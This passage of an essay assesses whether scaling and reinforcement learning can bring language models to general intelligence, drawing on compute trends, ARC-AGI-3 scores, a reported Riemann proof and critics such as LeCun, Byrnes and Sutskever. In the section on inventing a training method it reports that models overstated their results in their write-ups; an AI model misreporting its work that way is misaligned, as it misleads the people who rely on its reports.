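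The ceiling applies to a fixed model and fixed training data, and better engineering can raise it. When the researchers computed the network's final layer with more precise numbers, the estimated ceiling rose from 52 to 61 per cent, so part of the earlier limit was due to rounding errors. Other choices, such as the order of the training problems, mostly changed how fast a run approached its ceiling. A larger model helped a great deal, overtaking the smaller one with a sixth of the computing power for reinforcement learning, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated. A developer can therefore use the curve to decide when to stop a particular run, but it provides little evidence about the limits of reinforcement learning in general.

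### Ord's argument about cost

In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, published in October 2025, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning improves performance too little per unit of computing power for its scaling to continue for long. He starts from two graphs of scores on a mathematics competition, which OpenAI released with o1, its first reasoning model. In one, giving the model about 100 times more computing power to think about each question raises its score from roughly 20 to 80 per cent. In the other, about 100 times more reinforcement learning raises its score from roughly 33 to 66 per cent. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 per cent would take 10,000 times more training. The training curve for o3, the next model, looks similar, rising from 26 to 88 per cent over a 10,000-fold increase in training.

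Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the last. In a rougher comparison, Ord estimates that matching the gain from one such step would take 1,000 times more compute to answer each question, or a million times more compute for reinforcement learning.

He attributes this partly to the reward, which carries at most one bit about whether an answer is right, even if the answer is thousands of tokens long, while pretraining supplies a target for every token. That can't fully explain it, because needing a constant multiple of the computing power would shift the curve to the right without making it flatter. Longer answers may also contribute. If answers get longer in proportion to the number of updates, the total computation grows with the square of that number, so 100 times the computing power allows only ten times as many updates. That alone would halve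 the slope on a graph like OpenAI's.

Scaling up reinforcement learning was still good value at first because it was such a small part of the training budget. If it costs 1 per cent as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total training cost by only about 9 per cent. Once it costs as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that spending on the two was already equal for its Grok 4 model in July 2025. Ord expected perhaps one more jump beyond GPT-5 before the cheap gains ran out. Developers would then have to rely on models thinking for longer, which adds to the cost of every use.

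Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning helps largely by letting models make good use of longer answers, but disputes much of the rest of Ord's argument. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its charts, so Ord estimated the slopes from a few unlabelled points. Better algorithms can also change the slope, and Khatri and colleagues' best recipe improved more than twice as steeply as GRPO. The cost of reaching a given score also falls quickly. In April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score, at roughly a third of the cost.

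Ord's arithmetic about budgets is sound, but the 10,000-fold figure is too uncertain to forecast when progress will stop, because it describes one company's early methods on one kind of test. His comparison also leaves out the benefit of combining the two kinds of scaling, since reinforcement learning seems to work better on larger pretrained models.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities

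A different criticism is that reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to give answers it could already produce. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem and measuring pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

Suppose a pretrained model solves problem A in 20 per cent of attempts and problem B in 2 per cent. After reinforcement learning, it solves A in 90 per cent of attempts and never solves B. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 11 to 45 per cent. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the original model almost certainly solves both, and the new one solves only A.

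Yue and colleagues found this pattern across mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version in 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result, because when the researchers read the original model's working on the 25 hardest problems it had solved in a simpler test, they found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. The original models also already assigned fairly high probability to the trained models' solutions. By contrast, training a model on solutions written by a stronger model did widen the range of problems it could solve.

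These results depend on the number of attempts. A language model gives every token some probability, so even a very bad model would eventually write any proof if given enough attempts. With only 1,024 attempts, a one-in-a-million solution will almost never appear, but training on easier problems might make it common, much as reinforcement learning in the parity experiments led models to routinely write out their working.

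Later experiments found that reinforcement learning can either increase or reduce the number of problems a model can solve. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA reported in 2025 that longer training could increase it. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models of moderate size on 48,000 mathematics problems and gave them various tests, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. In mathematics, training usually raised success with one attempt but lowered success within 1,024 attempts, as Yue and colleagues had found. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the original Qwen model rarely solved, training raised its success from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent with one attempt and from 34 to 51 per cent with 1,024. On a set of programming contests, whether the number of problems it could solve in many attempts rose or fell depended on whether it had been trained on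 mathematics alone or on both mathematics and code.

Cheng and colleagues also sorted each model's answers to 240 questions by strategy, using 16 answers per question. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. Yet 12.7 per cent of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the original model's 16 answers to the same question. On one programming question, all 16 of the original model's answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's answers used a faster binary search. This doesn't prove that the strategies were new to the model, because 16 answers have a 44 per cent chance of missing a strategy that the original model uses 5 per cent of the time.

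Their theory explains how reweighting can produce both outcomes. Suppose a model chooses among three strategies with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and training rewards only the second and third. In the simplest case, the first disappears and the others keep their relative sizes, so their probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25. A new problem that needs the third strategy gets easier, while one that needs the first becomes unsolvable. The number of problems the model can solve therefore depends on which strategies training rewards and which ones the test requires.

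Yue and colleagues' finding holds for the models and tests they used, but it isn't a general law about reinforcement learning. Even if training only makes a model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce, that can matter a great deal in practice. A user without an automatic checker can't search 256 answers for the right one, and on a long task a model has to get many steps right in a row. Epoch AI goes further and says that reinforcement learning has enabled models to do some long tasks that earlier models could not do with any amount of thinking.

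### The pace in late 2026

Scaling could also accelerate if AI systems help to build better ones. In October 2026 Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on its new model, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, gives the details. DeepMind tracks its models with an index based on 92 tests. Since April the index had risen by 0.118 points a month, compared with 0.091 before, but the difference was not statistically significant. AI wrote more than 75 per cent of the company's working code, but about 88 per cent of changes still needed human involvement. Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more investment and computing power.

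DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression in an interview with the Financial Times at the end of November. According to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026), he attributed faster development and better performance to advances in recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to develop its successors. The two accounts are compatible, because the index rose about 30 per cent faster after April, which could be chance or a real speed-up that is still too small to confirm, and because DeepMind had released further models by the time he spoke. But the reports of the interview contain no new measurement, so the October figures remain the better evidence.

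An AI that helps build its successor is also not enough for runaway growth. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam estimates that this feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. On a simple reading, an improvement of 1 unit would then lead to at most another 0.2, then 0.04, and so on, totaling at most 1.25 units. Naam stresses that better data could change the estimate.

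In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024. This is growth of 2.5 times a year, down from roughly 6 times in 2023. Capacity to run AI agents has grown faster, because newer chips have more memory and move data more quickly. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports Epoch AI's estimate that all the chips sold by mid-2026 could run 4.6 times as much agent work as those sold by a year earlier, although their combined peak speed had grown only 2.6 times. Epoch AI expects this growth to slow, because moving from Nvidia's H200 chip to its GB300 multiplied agent capacity per chip by about 8, and the next generation should multiply it by only about 2.2.

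Developers have increased the size of their largest training runs even faster, by about 5 times a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. If that continues and the world's total capacity grows 2.6 times a year, a run that used 4 per cent of that capacity would need all of it after five years. Developers can take a larger share of the chips for a while, but eventually their runs can grow only as fast as the supply. In the 2022 formula, halving the loss above the floor takes 100 times more computing power. Developers would reach that in just under three years if the computing power used in their runs grew 5 times a year, and in five years if it grew 2.5 times a year.

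Supply shortages could also slow scaling. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who then ran DeepMind, said that shortages of memory chips were limiting how fast AI could scale, as Albergotti (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*. Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?* argues that scaling will probably continue until 2030 anyway, though it would require hundreds of billions of dollars and gigawatts of electricity.

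### How far a trend can be extended

A trend is good evidence of how a quantity will change in the near future, as long as the trend's causes continue. The scaling laws provide good evidence of this kind for pretraining loss, as do Khatri and colleagues' curves for pass rates on familiar problems over modest increases in computing power. Longer forecasts depend on the shape of the curve, which early data may not reveal. In the illustration above, the first three pass rates lie on a straight line when each step along the axis is a tenfold increase in computing power. Extending that line to a million GPU-hours predicts a pass rate of 74 per cent, while the S-curve that produced the numbers gives 61 per cent. Cheng and colleagues fitted both kinds of curve to their own training runs and found that the accuracy of the forecasts varied with the training data and the subject of the test.

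A ten-point gain on Epoch AI's index may not represent the same gain in ability at the top of the scale as at the bottom, so a straight line on the index doesn't show that ability grows at a constant rate. The index also relies on tasks with clear right answers, which are the easiest to use as rewards in reinforcement learning. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have accelerated on tasks whose results are hard to check.

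## Whether better performance amounts to general intelligence

The second premise of the argument from scale is that a system that performs well enough is generally intelligent. This is true by Legg and Hutter's definition if performance is measured across every possible environment. Any real test covers only a few, so in practice the premise depends on whether systems with high scores also do well on tasks unlike the ones developers trained them for. Sceptics have named several abilities they expected high-scoring systems to lack, and results from 2026 are relevant to most of them.

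### A proof that nobody had written

Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist who co-founded Unreasonable Labs, told Transformer that a language model is like a very dense net. More data and more parameters make the mesh finer, but some holes always remain, so Cao doubts that language models can invent anything truly new on their own. His company combines language models with a symbolic system, in which a program manipulates explicit concepts.

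NDTV (2026) reports that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, implies that the number of primes below x stays within roughly √x of a standard formula. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. A 76,000-line version existed five days after the announcement.

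This is strong evidence against the simple form of Cao's objection. Mathematicians had looked for a proof for 167 years without finding one, so Claude can't have copied it from its training data. The proof may combine known ideas in a new way, but most human proofs do the same.

Claude had unusually favourable conditions, because the problem already had an exact statement and a computer could reject any wrong step. Alpöge also guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Cao's examples of new ideas are concepts such as number and entropy, and inventing such a concept is a different task from proving a conjecture that somebody else has written down.

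How much the proof matters depends on the definition of general intelligence. It arguably counts as a revolutionary discovery, the highest of Chen and colleagues' three levels of evidence, but it wouldn't raise a model's score under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition.

### Puzzles designed to be new

Chollet expected language models to fail at a different kind of novelty. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2024, he called them a dead end for AGI. He also said OpenAI had set progress back by five to ten years because language models drew money away from other approaches, as Afifi-Sabet recalls in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*. He doubted that scaling-driven methods would solve his ARC puzzles, but called this an empirical question.

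The third set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out what each action does, what the goal is and how to reach it. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people solved all 135 games, while the best of four leading models scored 0.37 per cent. The score for a completed level is

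(human actions / AI actions)²

with a maximum of 1. A model that needs twice as many actions as the human standard gets 25 per cent, and one that needs three times as many gets 11 per cent. A rise in the score can therefore mean that a model solves more levels or that it solves the same levels faster.

| Model | Date (2026) | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March | 0.26% | – |
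| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and summarises long histories. These features contain no information about the games. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports a warning from researchers that Astra's record scores depend on heavy prompt optimisation, but that description doesn't fit the adapted setup well. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet made a similar distinction in July, accepting general settings that are available to every customer but not software built for the benchmark. With one such program, made by hand, Claude Opus 4.6 scored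 97.1 per cent on a game the program's designers knew and 0 per cent on one they didn't.

The gap between the two setups seems to come mainly from memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists scores for six levels of reasoning effort, which range from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent in the standard setup but only from 96.7 to 99.9 per cent in the adapted one. The level of effort hardly matters when Astra can keep its earlier reasoning. The standard setup is a little like giving a person their own notes but no memory of writing them, so the adapted score may be the fairer comparison with human players. Still, ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in either setup.

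These results contradict several of the test designers' stated expectations. ARC Prize had thought that AI systems might solve the games but would need many more actions than people. In the adapted setup, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer on average. In an earlier Scientific American interview, *AI’s Achilles Heel*, ARC Prize had described human learning as orders of magnitude more efficient than AI's. The average person scored 66 per cent on the previous set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, and GPT-6.2 Astra now scores 95.8 per cent. Chollet had expected a frontier model to master ARC-AGI-3 in about a year, depending on how directly developers targeted it. After Astra did so in six months, he said that progress had been about twice as fast as he expected, according to a comment in a forum thread opened by intenex.

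So Chollet's doubt about the puzzles was wrong, at least for the systems that companies now call language models. He could reply that these systems differ from the ones he criticised in 2024, because developers have since used reinforcement learning to teach them to reason at length. But that reply would narrow his claim from language models in general to those trained in one particular way.

It is harder to determine whether Astra is intelligent in Chollet's sense, because his definition gives less credit for a skill when a system had more relevant knowledge or practice beforehand. Counting actions measures experience within a game, but not what the model learned before it started. If OpenAI trained Astra on thousands of similar games, its efficiency would be less impressive than a person's. Even so, Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported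 in the spring that Chollet would regard any rapid rise in scores as real progress towards AGI. He said this when every model scored below 1 per cent, so he could not have chosen his standard to fit the result.

ARC Prize does not call Astra an AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, and the real world often has neither. The series is meant to measure the "residual gap" between AI and people, so each new version tests what current models do badly. For the next version, ARC Prize is considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI systems that improve themselves, which most people would also find hard. If ARC Prize can no longer find short puzzles that ordinary people solve and leading models don't, that would be better evidence of generality than any single score.

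The way Astra plays has also revived an old dispute over whether AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for about a decade. Astra writes compact notes in its own notation, recording where objects are, what the rules seem to be and which moves to make. When it can run code, it builds tools for each game, such as a maze solver and a program that predicts where guards will patrol. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the system impressive and considers himself vindicated. The result suggests that symbols are useful for this kind of task. But a neural network writes the notation, and nobody programmed the rules of the games into the network, so the result isn't evidence that deep learning can't produce symbolic reasoning. Marcus also says the key question is how robust the ability is, and he expects many failures on open-ended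 tasks.

Early reports about GPT-6.2 Astra partly bear him out, but they are impressions rather than measurements. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, collected reactions from users, most of them negative, though several people praised its work on hard mathematics. The model had a perfect score for inferring the goals of unfamiliar games, but Mowshowitz found that it often misjudges what a user wants. The roughly 30 people at the company Every tested it on their ordinary work, and none switched to it. They found that it stopped too early when building a complete piece of software.

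### Inventing a better training method

AI research is an especially important test because a system that could do it well might find what present systems lack. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) describes an experiment in which two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. They spent thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. If the human method had raised a score from 40 to 60, the models' methods would have raised it to 43 and 40.4. The models also overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models, which already had information about the human method, did better but did not fully solve the task.

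One might expect a model that helps to prove a famous conjecture to do better than this. A plausible explanation is that a proof checker gives a certain answer quickly and cheaply, while an experiment on a training method costs money and may succeed or fail by luck. The researcher then has to decide which ideas deserve another experiment. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gives models much more practice on problems whose answers can be checked quickly than on research of this kind.

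However, the experiment covered only one method, and the two models are no longer the strongest. The comparison was also demanding, because researchers around the world try many ideas and remember the few that work. One person with the same budget might not have found this method either. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra has since ranked first on TasteVal, a test of judgement about experiments, but the test has serious known problems and some of its answers may have leaked into the training data.

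### Learning to drive

On 22 November, Yann LeCun responded to the news of the Riemann proof and Elon Musk's claim that superintelligence had arrived. He said that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours of practice, while companies with billions of hours of data still have no car that can drive itself everywhere. He added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training.

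In replies quoted by NDTV, one user wrote that the 17-year-old had already had 17 years of training, and another that superhuman self-driving cars are already carrying passengers. Good evidence supports the second reply. Over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, Waymo's cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). The cars give more than half a million rides a week.

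But LeCun was talking about "level 5", which means driving anywhere a person could, and Waymo operates only in selected areas. Unusual situations still cause trouble. On 11 November California barred Waymo's cars from freeways because several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around the highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt, but most learner drivers would understand that the patrol cars were there to stop them.

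Waymo's cars have also had far more driving experience than human learners. Florida requires learners to log 50 supervised hours, as Transformer's reporter recalls, which is about 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour. Waymo's fleet has driven more than 100,000 times as far, and billions of miles more in simulation. Waymo didn't need all of that driving to reach its present level, but the gap is too large for this to change the conclusion. Waymo's record shows that deep learning can reach a very high level of skill, which is compatible with LeCun's criticism of how much data it takes. The record is also little evidence about language models, since Waymo's cars run on specialised systems.

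LeCun would largely accept the reply about 17 years of training. He has pointed out that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and, at an estimated 2 megabytes a second, has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes. That is roughly as much data as the text used to train the largest language models. He thinks children spend those years learning how the physical world works, which is why 20 hours of practice are later enough to learn to drive. He concludes that machines should also learn mainly by watching, and that text is too poor a source of information.

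His predictions about the limits of text have a mixed record. In 2022 he said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. In 2023, GPT-4 correctly answered a question about this example. Knowing such facts is different from acting on them, but language models have also started to control robots. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tested general-purpose models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. It also scored 41 per cent on the Ember-0 robotics benchmark, where the previous best was 20 per cent. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that language models can learn nothing useful about movement, although a simulation leaves out many of the difficulties of real objects, and an eight-year-old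 would probably do much better at everyday physical tasks.

### LeCun's alternative

LeCun wants to replace next-token prediction with the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. Suppose x is one part of a video and y is a later part. A system that predicts pixels has to guess the position of every leaf on a windy street. A JEPA instead uses an encoder E to turn each part into a list of numbers, and trains a predictor P to lower

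loss = distance between P(E(x)) and E(y)

The encoder can discard the leaves and keep the cars, but it could also produce the same numbers for every video. The loss would then be zero even though the system had learned nothing. Meta's video version, V-JEPA, avoids this by computing E(y) with a slowly changing copy of the encoder, much as DQN took its targets from a frozen copy of its network.

In 2025 researchers at Meta trained a model, V-JEPA 2, on more than a million hours of video, followed by about 62 hours of recordings from robot arms. They gave a robot a picture of the desired result, such as a cup in a new place. A program used the model to predict the results of different sequences of actions, and chose the sequence whose predicted result was closest to the encoded picture. In laboratories that had supplied none of the training data, the robot successfully picked up and placed unfamiliar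 objects in about 65 to 80 per cent of attempts.

This robot matches the common description better than a language model does, because it minimises a cost function over predicted states while it is running. It also needed very little robot data. But much of the evidence for this approach still comes from tasks like moving a cup, which is a long way from general intelligence. The head of Odyssey, another company that builds world models, told Transformer that current world models are roughly equivalent to GPT-2, a language model from 2019. He has an interest in promising rapid improvement, but his comparison also implies that nobody yet knows what these systems can do at scale. World models need videos of people doing ordinary tasks. These videos are much harder to collect than text, so companies pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry.

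### Byrnes's missing algorithm

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, thinks that present systems lack a learning algorithm that nobody has discovered. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, calls it a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and offers the human brain as proof that it exists:

1. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units. Byrnes regards it as a single, nearly uniform learning algorithm that starts out random.
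2. The design has to fit in the genome, so it can't be very complicated. Little evolution separates people from chimpanzees.
3. This one design invented farming, science and rockets, though evolution prepared it for none of them.
4. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories of how the cortex works, but no simulation based on them can do anything like what it does. The important ideas must therefore still be missing.

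Byrnes expects the algorithm to be a form of reinforcement learning. In his theory, the brain learns a model of the world by prediction, and innate drives such as hunger and the wish for company supply the reward. A critic learns to estimate how much reward a thought or plan will lead to, and the brain favours those with high estimates. The common description, "maximising a value over states", is a fair summary of this theory, so it may fit the theory better than it fits a language model.

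His forecasts are extreme. He guesses that a consumer graphics card would be enough to train such a system to human level, and that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take no more than 30 person-years of research. He thinks it will probably arrive in 5 to 25 years.

The argument from the brain shows that some learning algorithm can produce general intelligence, but not that language models can't. Byrnes believes they can't, but says his essay doesn't argue for this. The size of the genome doesn't distinguish brains from language models either, because the human genome holds about 750 megabytes of information and the code that trains a transformer is far smaller. General intelligence also may not require copying the cortex, just as building aeroplanes didn't require copying most details of birds.

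Byrnes's example of a test is founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help. People do this, and he expects language models never will. None of the results from 2026 meets that standard, though very few people do either.

In later discussions, he has given one reason for his pessimism. People created mathematics over thousands of years with no proof checker to correct them, but he thinks a language model training on its own conclusions would lock in its mistakes. For example, suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 40 per cent of attempts, takes a vote among 25 independent attempts, and trains on the winning answer. The vote will be wrong about 85 per cent of the time, and training will then make the model more confident in the error. If the model started at 60 per cent, the same procedure would usually strengthen the right answer.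 The model would therefore improve on questions it tends to get right and get worse on the others.

A reader replied that the model could learn from more than its own thought. A million copies could work for a week, running experiments and consulting people, and the developer could use the best results to train the next model. Human knowledge also accumulates largely because each generation teaches the next. This seems a good answer wherever the results can be checked externally, but it is weaker for questions where nobody can tell for years whether an idea was right.

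Byrnes also considers the objection that somebody would already have found such a valuable algorithm. He answers that a million-dollar prize had not produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and that the proof might still turn out to be elegant. A proof has since been found, and a version less than a two-hundredth as long followed within days. But a mathematician found the original with a language model, which supports another objection that Byrnes rejects, that language models will discover the next paradigm themselves. He expects them to be no more than helpful research tools, like search engines. In Alpöge's account, a language model already did more than that in mathematics, but Epoch AI's experiment suggests that Byrnes may still be right about research on learning algorithms.

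Byrnes used to say that language models would plateau. In early 2026 he said that "plateau" was the wrong word, because they can keep improving in some respects, as chess engines do, while never matching the brain in others. This slightly revised position is more plausible but harder to test, unless he specifies in advance which respects are which.

### Sutskever on generalisation

Ilya Sutskever makes a related criticism without relying on a theory of the brain. In the interview with Patel in November 2025, he said that the most fundamental problem with models is that they generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and another who does almost as well after 100 hours. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever said that models are like the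 first, only more so. He suspected that scores rise faster than usefulness because developers choose training tasks that resemble the benchmarks.

Evolution may have prepared people for the tasks they learn quickly. Adam Marblestone, who runs the research organisation Convergent Research, similarly told Transformer that people may be better at learning what matters in a human world, but not at learning in general. Sutskever accepts this explanation for sight and movement but doubts it for mathematics and programming, because they are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. If people learn these subjects reliably from little practice, they probably have a better learning method. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since older abilities such as planning and language may help a great deal with both subjects.

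Sutskever called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and said research would now matter more again. He thought 100 times more scale would make a difference but would not transform what AI can do. Soon afterwards he added that scaling would keep bringing improvements, but that something important would still be missing.

Nobody has tested the forecast about a hundredfold increase. If the largest training runs have kept growing about five times a year, they are only about five times larger than when he spoke. Yet in that time the Riemann proof was produced and scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1 per cent to 100, which many people would call transformative. Larger runs are probably not the only cause, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits years of research on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. This progress is evidence against the view that present methods were nearly exhausted,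 but it doesn't show how much scale alone would have achieved.

The learning results are similarly mixed. GPT-6 Astra learns a new game in fewer actions than most people, the kind of efficiency Sutskever said was missing. But the games are short and their rules never change. Sutskever's complaint was about whether skills carry over from training tasks to ordinary work, and the users who disliked GPT-6.2 Astra made much the same complaint a year later.

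### Why others expect scaling to suffice

People who expect current methods to be enough for general intelligence usually argue from past progress. *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate, gives a typical version of the argument. In this version, GPT-1 wrote like an elementary-school pupil in 2018, GPT-3 like a high-school student in 2020, and GPT-4 like an undergraduate in every subject at once in 2023. Claude 3 Opus had reached the level of a graduate student by 2024. People who extrapolate this trend expect later systems to match and then surpass human experts.

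A high examination score is weaker evidence of other abilities in a model than in a person. A child who passes a graduate examination has nearly always mastered what comes before it, whereas a model may have learned the harder material without the easier. GPT-4, for example, did very well on a university entrance test in mathematics but still made elementary mistakes in arithmetic.

Extrapolation has nonetheless predicted recent progress well. In July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, Alberto remarked in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that the benchmark would be out of date by the end of the year if the trend continued. Astra made it out of date by September, in the adapted setup.

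A second argument is that sceptics keep naming barriers that models soon overcome, such as LeCun's table and Chollet's puzzles. One user who replied to LeCun in November compared him to people who mocked ChatGPT in 2024 because it couldn't count the letters in "strawberry". This record is a good reason to distrust confident claims about what language models can never do, but a weaker reason to think that no barriers remain. The first barriers to fall are those that somebody has turned into a test, because developers can then measure their progress and train for it. Founding a company or opening up a new science is harder to train for, because it takes years and gives no quick score.

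Others argue that language models could lead to general intelligence without being general themselves. If they can do the research that leads to a general system, it makes little difference whether that system is still a language model. This argument avoids most of the sceptics' objections, including Byrnes's, because it depends on the narrower question of whether language models can do that research. There is still little evidence on this, and Epoch AI's experiment is one of the few direct tests.

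Developers are not relying entirely on scale. OpenAI recently hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, to study new architectures. Demis Hassabis has said that existing techniques might reach AGI with some innovation, but he thinks there is about a 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing.

### Surveys of researchers

In a survey of 475 AI researchers published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in March 2025, 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI (Voss, 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*). Sceptics often cite this figure, but the survey predates every 2026 result described here. The answers also depend on what each respondent counts as a current approach, a term as open to interpretation as "paradigm".

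Opinion varies greatly between groups. Byrnes estimates that more than 95 per cent of people who work on AI safety and governance expect a smooth path from language models to superintelligence. The figure is his impression, not a survey result, but if he is even roughly right, the two groups hold nearly opposite views.

Surveys about when AGI will arrive don't show whether researchers expect current methods to produce it, since it could arrive soon through a new method or late through the present one. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. In a similar survey a year earlier, the date was 2060.

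A group of forecasters with strong records on political events also made estimates in 2022. In the comments on *The case for AGI by 2030*, the post's author gives these estimates little weight because they came before ChatGPT and were badly wrong about the growth of computing power. The same reasoning applies to the surveys of researchers, who answered before they had seen the systems of 2026 and might answer quite differently now.
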